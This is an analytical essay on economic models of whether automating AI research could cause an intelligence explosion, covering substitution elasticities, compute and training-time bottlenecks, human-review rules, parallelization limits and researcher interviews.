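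For AI progress to keep accelerating, efficiency must improve fast enough for the supply of AI labour to outpace the growing difficulty of research, and the human share of tasks must shrink fast enough for the limit set by people to rise faster than that difficulty. Tadepalli also writes these conditions as rates of return, r_E = λη/β for efficiency and r_C = λμ/((1 − σ)β) for capability, which must both be above 1.

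Suppose λ and β are both 1 and σ is 0.5. When A doubles, research input has to double too, or the next doubling of A will take longer. If η is 1.2, AI labour grows by a factor of 2.3, which is more than enough. But if μ is only 0.3, the human share falls by just 19%, and the limit that human labour places on research input rises by a factor of only 1.5. Progress then eventually slows, even though AI labour is growing fast enough. If μ is 0.6, the human share falls by 34% and the limit rises by a factor of 2.3, so progress accelerates.

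A company can also fail in the opposite way, by teaching its AI new tasks without getting more work from each chip. Suppose it has 100 researchers and enough computing power for AI labour worth 1,000 more. Teaching the AI new tasks lets the company use that labour more fully. But unless each chip does more work, the labour is spread over more and more tasks, and the company's research input can never exceed that of 1,100 researchers.

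In this model, progress can keep accelerating even though people always do some of the research, but only if the human share keeps falling towards zero.

### What the data suggest

The level of AI technology has no natural unit, so Tadepalli cannot measure η, μ or β directly. He compares growth rates instead. If AI progressed at a steady rate while research staff grew, the extra staff must have just offset the growing difficulty of the work. This gives

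r_E = g_ν / g_R

r_C = g_α / ((1 − σ) g_R)

where g_ν is the growth rate of efficiency, g_α is the rate at which the human share shrinks, and g_R is the growth rate of research staff. He puts g_R at 0.86 a year on a logarithmic scale, where 0.69 is a doubling, because staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown about 2.4 times a year since late 2022.

For efficiency, Tadepalli pools four estimates, giving half the weight to one based on the falling cost of running models that reach a fixed score on a science test. The pooled rate is 0.92, so r_E is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. But the four estimates range from 0.09 to 1.17, and r_E would be about 0.1 using only the lowest and about 1.4 using only the highest. The lowest comes from a study that attributed most of the efficiency gains since 2012 to methods that help only in larger training runs, which might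 not be possible in an explosion with fixed hardware.

The human share is harder to measure, because no public list shows every task in AI research and who does it. Tadepalli infers how fast that share shrinks from METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes with 50% success, measured by how long a skilled person takes. The horizon of the leading models has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46% of that growth to better software and the rest to more computing power for training. He uses METR's tasks to estimate how research hours divide between short and long tasks. On those tasks, each time the horizon doubles, AI takes over about 60% of the work that people still do. The result is an r_C of 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

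The 60% figure depends on only 15 tasks, those that took people more than four hours. If Tadepalli fitted the same curve to all the tasks above one hour, the figure would be about 30% and r_C would fall to 1.4. Setting σ to 0 instead of 0.61 would also lower r_C to about 1.4. Making both changes would lower it to 0.53, and the capability condition would fail. The method also assumes that a task is hard to automate only because it is long, but choosing a research question may take ten minutes and still be one of the last tasks that people hand over to AI.

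Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, each with inputs drawn at random from ranges based on the published evidence.

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold, so there is an explosion | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither holds | 7% |

He warns that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges he chose to span noisy historical estimates. The median r_C in the simulations is 2.01, well below 3.45, because the ranges for σ and for the split of research hours extend further below his central values than above them. He puts more trust in the finding that efficiency has the lower return in 80% of the simulations. By this estimate, a shortage of AI labour is more likely than the human tasks to prevent an explosion. Explosions occur in 85% of the fifth of simulations with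 the fastest efficiency progress and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

The model leaves out experiment compute, although a shortage of it could prevent an explosion even if both conditions held. It also treats AI that chooses experiments better than any person as merely more efficient at that task, so it cannot represent an explosion driven by superhuman judgement. The growth rates also come from different periods. Tadepalli's main efficiency estimate covers April 2024 to November 2025, while the staff figures start in late 2022.

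### When a rule keeps some tasks human

The capability condition requires the human share to keep falling. A rule could stop that decline, for example by requiring people to review one in every hundred experiments, however capable AI becomes. Tadepalli does not analyse such a rule, so the rest of this argument extends his equations and is not one of his results.

Let f be the smallest human share that the rule allows. Once 1 − α has fallen to f, it stays there, which amounts to setting μ to 0. The capability return is then 0, and no gain in efficiency can compensate. Research input can never exceed

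L / f^(1/(1 − σ))

This limit is fixed as long as the staff is fixed. The growth rate g is at most δ times the limit raised to the power λ, times A^(−β). Since β is positive, the growth rate eventually falls as A rises. AI continues to improve, but by a smaller percentage each year. The limit is proportional to L, so the company could raise it by hiring, but then the human staff would no longer be fixed.

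How much this matters in practice depends on how high the limit is. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. They assume that AI systems with expert ability would cost no more to run than today's. For a company with 5,000 researchers, that would be AI labour equivalent to 4,000 times its research staff. The last column of the table shows the resulting research input, and all the figures are multiples of the input before automation.

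| Human share f | Limit at σ = 0 | Limit at σ = 0.61 | Input at σ = 0.61 with AI labour worth 4,000 times the staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 366 | 282 |
| 5% | 20 | 2,170 | 1,020 |
| 1% | 100 | 134,000 | 3,500 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 49 million | 3,995 |

If AI could do every task, the company's research input would be 4,001. At σ = 0.61, a rule that keeps 1% of tasks human reduces that by only about an eighth. The company would run out of AI labour long before its input reached the limit of 134,000, and it might run out of computing power for experiments or ideas worth testing even sooner. At σ = 0, the same rule cuts the input from 4,001 to 100.

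The rule also reduces research input by more as AI becomes more efficient. If each chip supplied 100 times as much AI labour, the 1% rule would reduce research input by about four fifths at σ = 0.61, instead of by an eighth.

Growth could also speed up a great deal before slowing. If λ and β were both 1 and a company could somehow reach the limit of 366 at once, AI would at first improve 366 times as fast as before, and the growth rate would not fall back to its original level until A had risen 366-fold. Tadepalli defines an explosion by what happens as A grows without bound, so this would not count as one, even though it is a larger change than most people mean by the word.

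A σ of 0.61 is probably too high for a compulsory step. It is meant to describe research tasks in general, where more coding can partly make up for less reading, but no amount of coding makes up for a missing signature. The right-hand columns may therefore fit a ban on AI doing certain kinds of research better than a sign-off. The model also includes labour but not waiting time, which caused most of the delay in the earlier example of the director's approval.

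Some rules requiring human involvement set no minimum for the human share of the work. If a person has to sign off once on each new model, that share shrinks as the research behind each model grows, as in Gustafson's argument. A rule that requires people to review a fixed proportion of experiments does set a minimum, because the human work grows with the research.

Tadepalli suggests that a government wanting to prevent an explosion should target efficiency instead. In his model, it would be enough to keep r_E at or below 1, which is only about 6% below his central estimate. The size of the cut needed is very uncertain, though, because r_E could be anywhere from 0.45 to 2.52.

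### Automating faster than bottlenecks form

Even without such a rule, some tasks may stay human for a long time because AI is slow to learn them. Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin and colleagues studied this in a 2026 paper on feedback loops between technologies. According to Chan and colleagues, the paper finds that automating both software and hardware research fast enough could in principle cause an intelligence explosion despite bottlenecks. In the paper, an explosion means that quantities such as automated research labour and economic output become infinite in finite time.

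Several feedback loops that are each too weak to sustain acceleration can sustain it together. Suppose, for illustration, that a 1% improvement in software raises the rate at which researchers improve software by 0.7%, and a 1% improvement in hardware raises it by another 0.4%. Suppose hardware research responds in the same way, 0.7% to hardware and 0.4% to software. Neither technology can accelerate by itself, because 0.7 is less than 1. But if both improve by 1%, the rate of improvement in each rises by 1.1%, and growth accelerates. The general test for acceleration is whether the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of all such responses exceeds 1, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) takes from the Davidson paper.

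The hardware loop is slow because better chips require manufacturing and construction cycles that take years. Automation also can't remove every bottleneck. If a rule requires humans to do a task, AI cannot take it over, though a richer company could hire more people to do it.

Hard-to-automate tasks are one of four frictions that Chan and colleagues examine. They consider the evidence on these tasks indirect, since nobody has data on which tasks will prove difficult or how much they would slow progress. They find the evidence on a second friction, diminishing returns, more favourable to an explosion, because estimates of r after full automation are mostly above 1. The third friction is the supply of computing power and data, on which they find the evidence mixed. The supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. Models can produce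 their own training material in fields such as mathematics and coding, where a machine can check the answers, but biology may need slow experiments in the real world. The fourth friction is the time that processes such as training runs take.

The frictions could also combine. In Tadepalli's simulations, one condition holds in 56% of cases and the other in 85%, but both hold in only 49%. Adding a third condition for experiments or training time could only lower that figure.

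### Is progress accelerating by itself already?

Cunningham and colleagues test whether the feedback is strong enough today. They measure AI models' ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale from Epoch AI that combines the results of many benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

They assume that doubling research effort doubles the efficiency of AI algorithms, because both efficiency and the inputs to research have roughly tripled each year. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. Progress can therefore sustain its own acceleration only if 4.5 extra points are enough to double research effort again, which requires research productivity to rise by about 15% per point.

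They then estimate how much each point has raised engineers' productivity. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a survey Anthropic published with its Mythos Preview model in April 2026, the company's engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required about a twelvefold gain.

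The true figure for that period may well be lower than 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated their uplift. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2% to 4% per point over the same 16 points. Uplift on a person's own tasks also overstates the effect on research as a whole, because research needs computing power as well as labour.

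The 15% threshold is no more certain. It assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate of ten times. If that were right and all else stayed the same, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and a return of 9% would already exceed it. At 2.5 times a year, the threshold would be 18%. The result depends heavily on the rate of efficiency progress, which is also the largest source of uncertainty in Tadepalli's simulations.

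The return per point is probably rising, whatever its true average. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Some newer figures also suggest a rise. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power spent on running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. By August, Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's research and development, up from 1% in March. These figures suggest that 9% is out of date as an estimate of what the latest models add, but they don't provide a new estimate, because they measure how much companies use AI, not how much more research they get done. Chan and colleagues say that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold, but they cite an earlier version of the Cunningham paper, so this is not independent confirmation.

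Acceleration might not last even after AI progress crosses the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues describe growth spurts, in which AI speeds up only some of the work. Suppose two processes each use half of an AI model's computation, and AI research can improve only one of them. Progress may accelerate at first, but total computation can never fall by more than half, by Amdahl's law applied to algorithms. Human work can also end a spurt. If AI agents can help with only some parts of research, the remaining human tasks take up a growing share of the work. Each further point on the index then adds less to research effort, and the return can fall back below the threshold.

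## Would computing power limit AI research before people do?

Even if AI could do every research task that people do now, and no rule kept a person involved, it would still have to test ideas, because nobody can reliably tell in advance which changes will improve a model. Tests use compute, and every company has a limited amount for experiments. Training a new model also takes weeks or months, whether a person or an AI decides to train it.

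### Too few chips or too long a wait

A shortage of chips is a different problem from a long wait for results. Suppose each experiment occupies 100 chips for 10 days, and a company has 1,000 chips. It can run ten experiments at a time, or about 365 a year, and doubling the chips doubles both numbers. But each experiment still takes ten days, so if every experiment depends on the result of the one before, the company can finish only 36 a year, however many chips it buys.

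The stock of chips is an input to research, as labour is, so the elasticity of substitution (σ) between them determines how far extra labour can make up for a shortage of chips. If a run takes ten days, that time is a serial step in Amdahl's sense. The distinction between these two limits is not sharp, because a company can sometimes finish a run sooner by spreading it over more chips.

AI labour could grow much faster than companies acquire chips. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that OpenAI's stock of computing power grows about 2.2 times a year, and that each further tenfold increase adds about a year to the time it takes to build. Even at 2.2 times a year, the stock would take more than ten years to grow 4,000-fold, the factor by which AI labour might outnumber the research staff in the earlier example.

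Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, an essay from early 2025, argues that AI companies were already short of computing power for experiments rather than researchers. It quotes a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini models, who guessed that the programme would go "maybe five times faster with 10 times more compute". The essay also argues that chips for experiments cost a company billions of dollars, so hiring more people would be worthwhile if the chips stood idle for lack of ideas.

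Automated AI researchers run on chips that the company could otherwise use for experiments. Inference Magazine concludes that a company should run no copies of an AI researcher whose ideas are only as good as those of its best people. That goes too far, because an AI system that only catches bugs before an experiment starts may save more computing power than it uses. OpenAI has increased the share of its research computing power used for AI coding a hundredfold, which suggests that at least one company finds this use of computing power worthwhile.

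### Evidence from company spending

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ between research labour and compute from what AI companies bought. In their model, the quality of algorithms, A, improves according to

dA/dt = θ A^φ F(K, L)^λ

where K is research compute, L is research labour from people and AI together, and θ is a constant. As in Tadepalli's model, λ allows for duplicated effort, and 1 − φ plays the part of his β, the rate at which research gets harder. The function F combines compute and labour with an elasticity of σ.

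With hardware fixed, better algorithms increase L but not K. If σ is below 1, K sets a ceiling on F, and growth in A can keep accelerating only if φ is above 1. But if φ were above 1, a fixed team of human researchers would cause an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, F keeps rising with L, and the condition becomes φ + λ > 1. When φ is below 1, this is equivalent to r > 1, where r = λ/(1 − φ) is the returns to research effort.

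To estimate σ, they assumed that companies get their research as cheaply as they can. Such a company buys more of whatever has become relatively cheap, and the size of the switch reveals σ:

ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/p) + constant

Here H is the number of staff, w is their pay and p is the price of compute. If pay doubles relative to the price of compute and the company responds by using four times as much compute per employee, σ is 2. If it uses only 1.4 times as much, σ is about 0.5.

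The data consist of 27 observations, each for one company in one year, covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Pay figures came from company accounts where available, and otherwise from sources such as job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for research compute, from a news report that in 2024 OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training. They applied that ratio to every company in every year.

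They then estimated σ in two versions of the model. In the first, K is total research compute and σ is 2.58, so labour can readily replace compute. In the second, K is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, which is proportional to research compute divided by training compute. Here σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

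### Must experiments grow with the largest models?

The same purchases can support opposite answers, as a simplified example shows. Suppose that over several years a company's pay and staff numbers stay the same, compute becomes ten times cheaper, and the largest training run becomes 100 times bigger. The company responds by buying 100 times as much research compute.

If we measure total compute, labour has become ten times more expensive relative to compute, and the company uses 100 times as much compute per researcher. σ is therefore log 100/log 10, or 2. If we instead count frontier-sized experiments, each one needs 100 times the compute at a tenth of the price, so it costs ten times as much as before. The company still runs the same number per researcher despite the higher cost, so σ is 0.

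Whether computing power would limit AI research before people do depends on whether useful experiments must grow in step with the largest models. If tests on small models still predict what will work on huge ones, total compute is the right measure, and abundant AI labour can make up for a shortage of compute. If only large tests are informative, a company needs more chips to do research much faster.

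The data cannot settle this, partly because of the assumption that research compute is always a third of training compute. That assumption makes the number of frontier-sized experiments the same for every company in every year. Whitfill and Wu say their second estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. However, the error would have to be large to reverse the result. In the simplified example, σ would be 0.3 if the company had really halved the number of frontier-sized experiments. The number would have to fall to a tenth of its original value for σ to reach 1.

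They also repeated both estimates with different data and methods.

| Variation | σ with total research compute | σ with frontier-sized experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local pay levels used to correct for reverse causation | 2.77 | 0.13 |

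Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but 0.89 is below 1, while the main estimate is above it. With a standard error of 0.10, the true value could also be slightly above 1. The first column is therefore less certain than its main estimate suggests.

They don't choose between the two versions. The version with total compute has better data, but if it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not have changed σ, and σ changed enormously. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues still relied on this study in their paper on an intelligence explosion. They want companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers.

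### Forethought's case against a hard limit

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that a shortage of compute probably wouldn't stop such an explosion in its early stages. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, presents the essay as a rough note.

The essay responds to an objection from Epoch AI, which cited an estimate of 0.7 for σ between labour and capital in American manufacturing. If compute and labour start with equal weight, and labour becomes unlimited while compute stays fixed, the maximum speedup is 2^(σ/(1 − σ)). This is the same formula as the earlier limit for people who can't change tasks, with compute in place of the people and half of the tasks automated.

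| σ | Maximum speedup with fixed compute |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 4 |
| 0.71 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 32 |
| 0.87 | 102 |
| 0.91 | 1,024 |

Forethought considers a maximum below 10 implausible, given how much unlimited, highly capable researchers could do with today's chips. It estimates that σ for AI research is most likely between 0.83 and 1. That judgement is based largely on conversations with AI researchers, and Forethought acknowledges that a sceptic could simply accept a low maximum.

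Some of the essay's reasons concern the economic estimates. Economists often estimate σ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, whereas an explosion would change it by factors of thousands. σ also tends to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because firms find new ways of working that suit the inputs they have. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer or faster. The essay cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best employee rather than the median one.

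Another reason is that experiments come to need less compute. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability with the same chips. This helps less if experiments have to grow along with the largest models, because the company will use the same improvement to make those models more capable. Whitfill and Wu, as well as Chan and colleagues, point out that the ratio of research compute to training compute stays the same in that case.

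Forethought replies that experiments may not have to grow as fast as the largest training runs. It says that over the past decade, those runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of frontier-sized experiments the world could run fell significantly, yet algorithms kept improving. This is good evidence against a σ of 0, and it contradicts the constant ratio that Whitfill and Wu assumed. It is weaker evidence that σ is near 1, because the number of researchers and the total amount of compute were both rising and may have compensated for the drop in possible frontier-sized experiments.

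There is also direct evidence that small experiments can predict the results of large ones. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) notes that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. But predicting how a known method will perform at a larger scale is easier than discovering which new method will work there. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives large gains in large training runs but relatively small gains in small ones, so a researcher experimenting only at small scale might have underrated it.

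Forethought argues that, while hardware was growing, each new scale gave researchers a fresh set of easy discoveries, and that this supply would stop if hardware were fixed. Largely for reasons like this, it lowers its best guess for r from between 1 and 4 to between 0.5 and 2. At the lower end of the new range, progress would slow down even after full automation.

AI researchers could also waste less compute. They could find design flaws before running an experiment, stop the experiment as soon as the answer is clear, and analyse every result in depth. They could also concentrate on work that needs few chips, such as improving prompts or the software that connects a model to tools. Forethought argues that only one such approach has to work. But that approach would have to keep producing gains for a long time, and nobody has shown that the ones that need little compute can.

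The essay's final forecast is a 10% to 40% chance that better software, without more hardware, could achieve the equivalent of a 100,000-fold increase in training compute in less than a year.

### Five researchers and 900 times the labour

In March 2024, interviewers asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine that every employee had been replaced by 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. That would give a company 900 times as much cognitive labour. The copies would be no more skilled than the originals and would run on additional chips, while compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its usual rate. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports that the researchers estimated an overall speedup of roughly 2 to 20 times.

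| Researcher | Speedup of one past project | Speedup of AI progress overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 for the next 3 years' worth of progress, 3 for the next 30 |
| 2 | 2 to 10 | 3.3 for the next 5 years' worth |
| 3 | 8 to 11, possibly far more | 20 for the next 60 years' worth |
| 4 | 10 | 10 for the next 3 years' worth, about 3 for the next 10 |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 for the next 3 years' worth, 5 to 10 for the next 10 |

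Most interviewees named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint. One said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for chips. A backlog results from a shortage of compute, while the running time of each experiment is a serial step, and the interviews don't separate the two.

The researchers disagreed most about how much computing power better work could save. Their estimates of the gain ranged from 5% to a factor of ten for running experiments at the smallest workable scale, and from 5% to a factor of five for eliminating bugs. One researcher thought that people already choose experiments well and that noisy results limit how much better anyone could do. Another suspected that a few experiments provide most of the value, in which case choosing better could help a great deal. Another concern was that small tests could miss methods that only help larger models. Training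 a model on human ratings of its answers improved GPT-3 and GPT-4, but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2.

With the equal weights from Forethought's essay, 900 times the labour doubles the speed of research at a σ of 0.5 and makes it 20 times faster at a σ of about 0.93. The interviews are therefore consistent with almost any view of compute bottlenecks. Forethought's preferred range for σ, 0.83 to 1, would make research about 10 to 30 times faster, which is more than most of the five interviewees expected.

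That comparison is unfair to Forethought for two reasons. The researchers were estimating AI progress as a whole, including the part that comes from growing compute, which doesn't speed up in the scenario. If growing compute accounted for half of normal progress, software would have to improve five times as fast to make overall progress three times as fast. The scenario also ruled out AI researchers more able than the existing staff, and several of Forethought's arguments depend on having such researchers.

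Five people are a very small sample, and the interviewers found them through their own contacts. Forethought thinks the group best represents researchers who expect fairly rapid progress. The interviews also took place before AI agents wrote most of the code at AI companies, so the participants had little experience of how abundant AI labour affects a research group.

### Training time as a serial step

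Even a company with plenty of chips has to wait for a training run to finish. Epoch AI found that training time for leading language models had grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. It expects the growth to end around 2027, because runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense.

If a company takes 300 days to develop a model, and the final training run takes 100 of them, Amdahl's law implies that the company could produce models at most three times as often, even with no people involved.

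A company can partly choose how long a training run lasts, unlike a legal waiting period. A longer run gets more capability from the same chips but delays the model. When progress is fast, a model that takes months to train may be out of date by the time it is ready, so companies would have a strong reason to choose shorter runs. Forethought gives the example of a training run that takes two months. If training methods became 30 times as efficient, the company could finish in a third of the time and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a larger model.

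If every training run is shorter than the last by a constant proportion, training time delays an intelligence explosion without preventing it. Suppose a company's first run takes 100 days and each later one takes 80% as long as the one before. The runs then take 100, 80, 64 days and so on, and their total never exceeds 500 days, however many models the company trains. If every run instead takes 100 days, the company can train only three or four models a year in sequence.

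Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much retraining would delay such an explosion. In its spreadsheet model, retraining makes the explosion take about three times as long if the first training run lasts 100 days, and about twice as long if it lasts 30. With a 100-day first run, the explosion takes more than ten months except under very extreme assumptions.

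Any part of an efficiency gain that goes to shortening the next training run can't also improve the next model. Forethought accepts that sustaining the pace of improvement might leave none of the gain for shortening runs.

### What a human step costs when compute is scarce

A long training run can make a human step hard to notice, as 100 days of machine work did with a ten-day review in the earlier example. If the run can't start until the person has finished, a five-day delay makes a 100-day cycle 5% longer, but it would double a five-day cycle. Human steps therefore slow research least, proportionally, when training runs are long, and slow it more as companies shorten their runs.

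A shortage of chips has a similar effect only if the chips have other work to do. When a company has a backlog of unrelated experiments, the chips stay busy while a person considers one result, and the total number of experiments doesn't fall. If the whole backlog depends on that person's decision, the chips sit idle, and the company loses computing power as well as time.

Scarce compute also makes it more important to choose experiments well. Suppose a company has enough chips for 100 experiments a month, and the experiments people choose succeed twice as often as the ones AI chooses. Letting AI choose would save the time people spend deciding, but it would halve the number of successes from the same chips. As long as people choose that much better and can keep the chips busy, the company makes faster progress by letting them choose.

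## How do the Epoch and Forethought models treat people and computing power?

A forecast of automated AI research depends heavily on when the model begins. A model that begins today has to include the research people still do and the rate at which AI takes it over. If the model begins when AI can do all the research, it has no people in it, so computing power is the main scarce input. Epoch AI has published models of both kinds, while Forethought's main forecasts begin after full automation.

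### Automating one task after another

Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric framework is an early model that begins with people still at work. Epoch AI hosted an interactive version of it. As Davidson and Houlden (2025) explain in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, the framework covers all the inputs to AI progress, including research on chips and rising spending on computing power. It also allows for partial automation, in which AI takes over some tasks while people do the rest. Computing power grows during the forecast.

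GATE, Epoch AI's 2025 model of AI and the economy, has a similar structure. As computing power grows, AI can do more of the economy's tasks, and the tasks it cannot yet do hold back output. Tadepalli took a σ of 0.61 from GATE. With that value, his formula limits the increase in research input to 5.9-fold when AI does half of the tasks. The limit would be twofold if σ were 0 and 59-fold if it were 0.83. The limit disappears once AI does every task, whatever σ is.

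A gradual model's forecasts therefore depend on σ between human and automated tasks, but only for the years before full automation. A model that starts once automation is complete can omit that σ, but it still has to include a σ between labour and computing power, which may have a quite different value.

Leaving out the gradual stage can also make an explosion look larger than it would be. Davidson and Houlden point out that if fully automated research would improve software 30 times as fast as people do, earlier systems may already have made progress ten times as fast. Those systems would have found many of the easiest improvements, leaving the harder ones for later systems.

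### A limit on working in parallel

In most models of automated research, extra researchers always help. In Tadepalli's growth equation, g = δR^λA^(−β), doubling research input R multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, however large R already is. With λ at 0.6, a thousand times the research input makes progress 63 times faster, and a million times makes it 4,000 times faster. Ho and Whitfill object in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) that even infinitely many brilliant researchers could not make infinite progress in five minutes.

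Trammell puts a limit into the model. He replaces R with an effective research input, E, which is either the raw research input or the amount that parallelization technology can handle, P, whichever is smaller. Written as a formula, this is

E = min(R, P)

Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project, are an example of parallelization technology. If research input is already above P, more researchers add nothing until this technology improves.

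Whether progress keeps accelerating then depends partly on how fast P grows. Suppose λ and β are 1, so the growth rate is proportional to E/A, and research input grows like A^1.5 because better AI is both cheaper to run and more capable. If R and P start out equal, the growth rate changes as follows.

| How P grows as AI technology improves | Growth rate after A has risen 1,000-fold |
|---|---|
| Like A^1.5, or faster | 32 times the original rate |
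| Like A^1.2 | 4 times the original rate |
| Like A | The original rate |

The numbers are illustrative, but the rows correspond to Trammell's three cases. If parallelization technology grows as fast as research input, the usual forecast is unchanged. If it grows more slowly than research input but faster than the general level of technology, there is still an explosion, but a slower one. If it grows only as fast as the general level, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely. This one-off rise is plausible because AI agents should be easier to coordinate than people. A new copy can start with the same knowledge as the others, and agents can share code and experiment logs without years of training.

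Like Amdahl's law, this model limits how much extra workers can speed up research. The main difference is that P can grow, while Amdahl's serial share is fixed. The two formulas also approach the limit differently. With a serial share of 10%, Amdahl's formula gives a speedup of 5.3 when the rest of the work is ten times faster. With P at ten times the original research input, Trammell's rule gives the full tenfold increase in effective input, because nothing slows research until it reaches the limit.

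A smoother version connects them exactly. Ho and Whitfill describe a form of Trammell's proposal that combines research input with the level of software, using an elasticity below 1, so that the limit takes effect gradually. Suppose the elasticity between R and P is 0.5, with a weight of 1 − h on R and h on P. Then

E = 1 / ((1 − h)/R + h/P)

If P stays at 1 and R rises from 1 to a, this reduces to Amdahl's formula, so Amdahl's law is a special case in which parallelization technology never improves. Kwa obtained the same formula with σ = 0 because his researcher can move time between tasks, while the weights here are fixed.

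The limit applies to the number of researchers, so progress could still accelerate if AI researchers became better at choosing experiments or more varied in how they think. Variety matters because copies of one model tend to share the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

### Forethought's feedback loop

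In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Forethought begins with AI that can do all research on AI software, running on a fixed stock of chips. It explains the feedback loop with a toy model in which progress consists of writing papers. At first, the chips can run one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers.

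Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly research gets harder. If the second doubling takes 6 papers and the third takes 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the second takes 3 papers and the third 4.5, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, and progress speeds up. If that pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. Research gets harder in both cases, but in the second case the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty.

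The returns to research effort, r, measure this balance as the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. For example, r is 0.63 if each doubling of software needs three times as many papers as the last, and 1.71 if it needs one and a half times as many. In the toy model, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, so doublings get shorter only if r is above 1.

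Progress can still be fast if r is below 1. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, each later doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold in under a year. If r is 3 instead, the second doubling takes 19 days, the third 12 and the fourth under 8. Forethought expects r to fall eventually as software approaches physical limits.

In this essay, Forethought allows for fixed hardware by lowering its estimate of r rather than by choosing a value for σ between labour and computing power. This gives the range of 0.5 to 2 in the previous section. If more chips arrived during an explosion, progress would be faster.

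People have no part in the loop, but Forethought discusses how they might control its pace. If they imposed restrictions whenever progress seemed too fast and lifted them whenever it seemed too slow, as governments did with COVID lockdowns, they might keep growth close to a constant exponential rate. Forethought also proposes that companies commit to a maximum pace of software progress, for instance five times the recent rate, and exceed it only with safeguards in place. One possible safeguard is to require an outside party to approve high-stakes decisions. This would add a compulsory human step, but the model has no variable for the resulting delay.

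A companion piece, Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), extends the argument to chips. It gives a 50% chance that the software loop could sustain acceleration by itself. The chance is about 65% for a loop in which AI designs better chips, and about 80% for one in which AI and robots manufacture more of them. Because the loops reinforce one another, their r values can be added, and all three combined have about a 90% chance of sustaining acceleration. These figures leave out regulation and other human bottlenecks, and Forethought says the real likelihood is lower.

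### How much progress in a year?

Davidson and Houlden use the feedback loop to make a forecast. The forecast begins when AI supplies 900 times the labour of a company's researchers, as in the 2024 interviews. They assume that computing power for research stays constant from then on, and that nobody pauses the work to understand new developments, check that the AI is safe or assess legal risks.

In the notation used so far, their equations are

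F = L^ω K^(1 − ω)

dA/dt = δ F^λ A^(1 − β)

Here A is the level of software, L is cognitive labour, K is computing power for experiments, and ω is the weight on labour. In the first equation σ is 1, so doubling labour multiplies research input by 2^ω, however much labour there already is. The AI systems do the research, so L rises in proportion to A, while K is constant. The growth rate of A is therefore proportional to A^(λω − β), and each doubling of software takes 2^(β − λω) times as long as the last.

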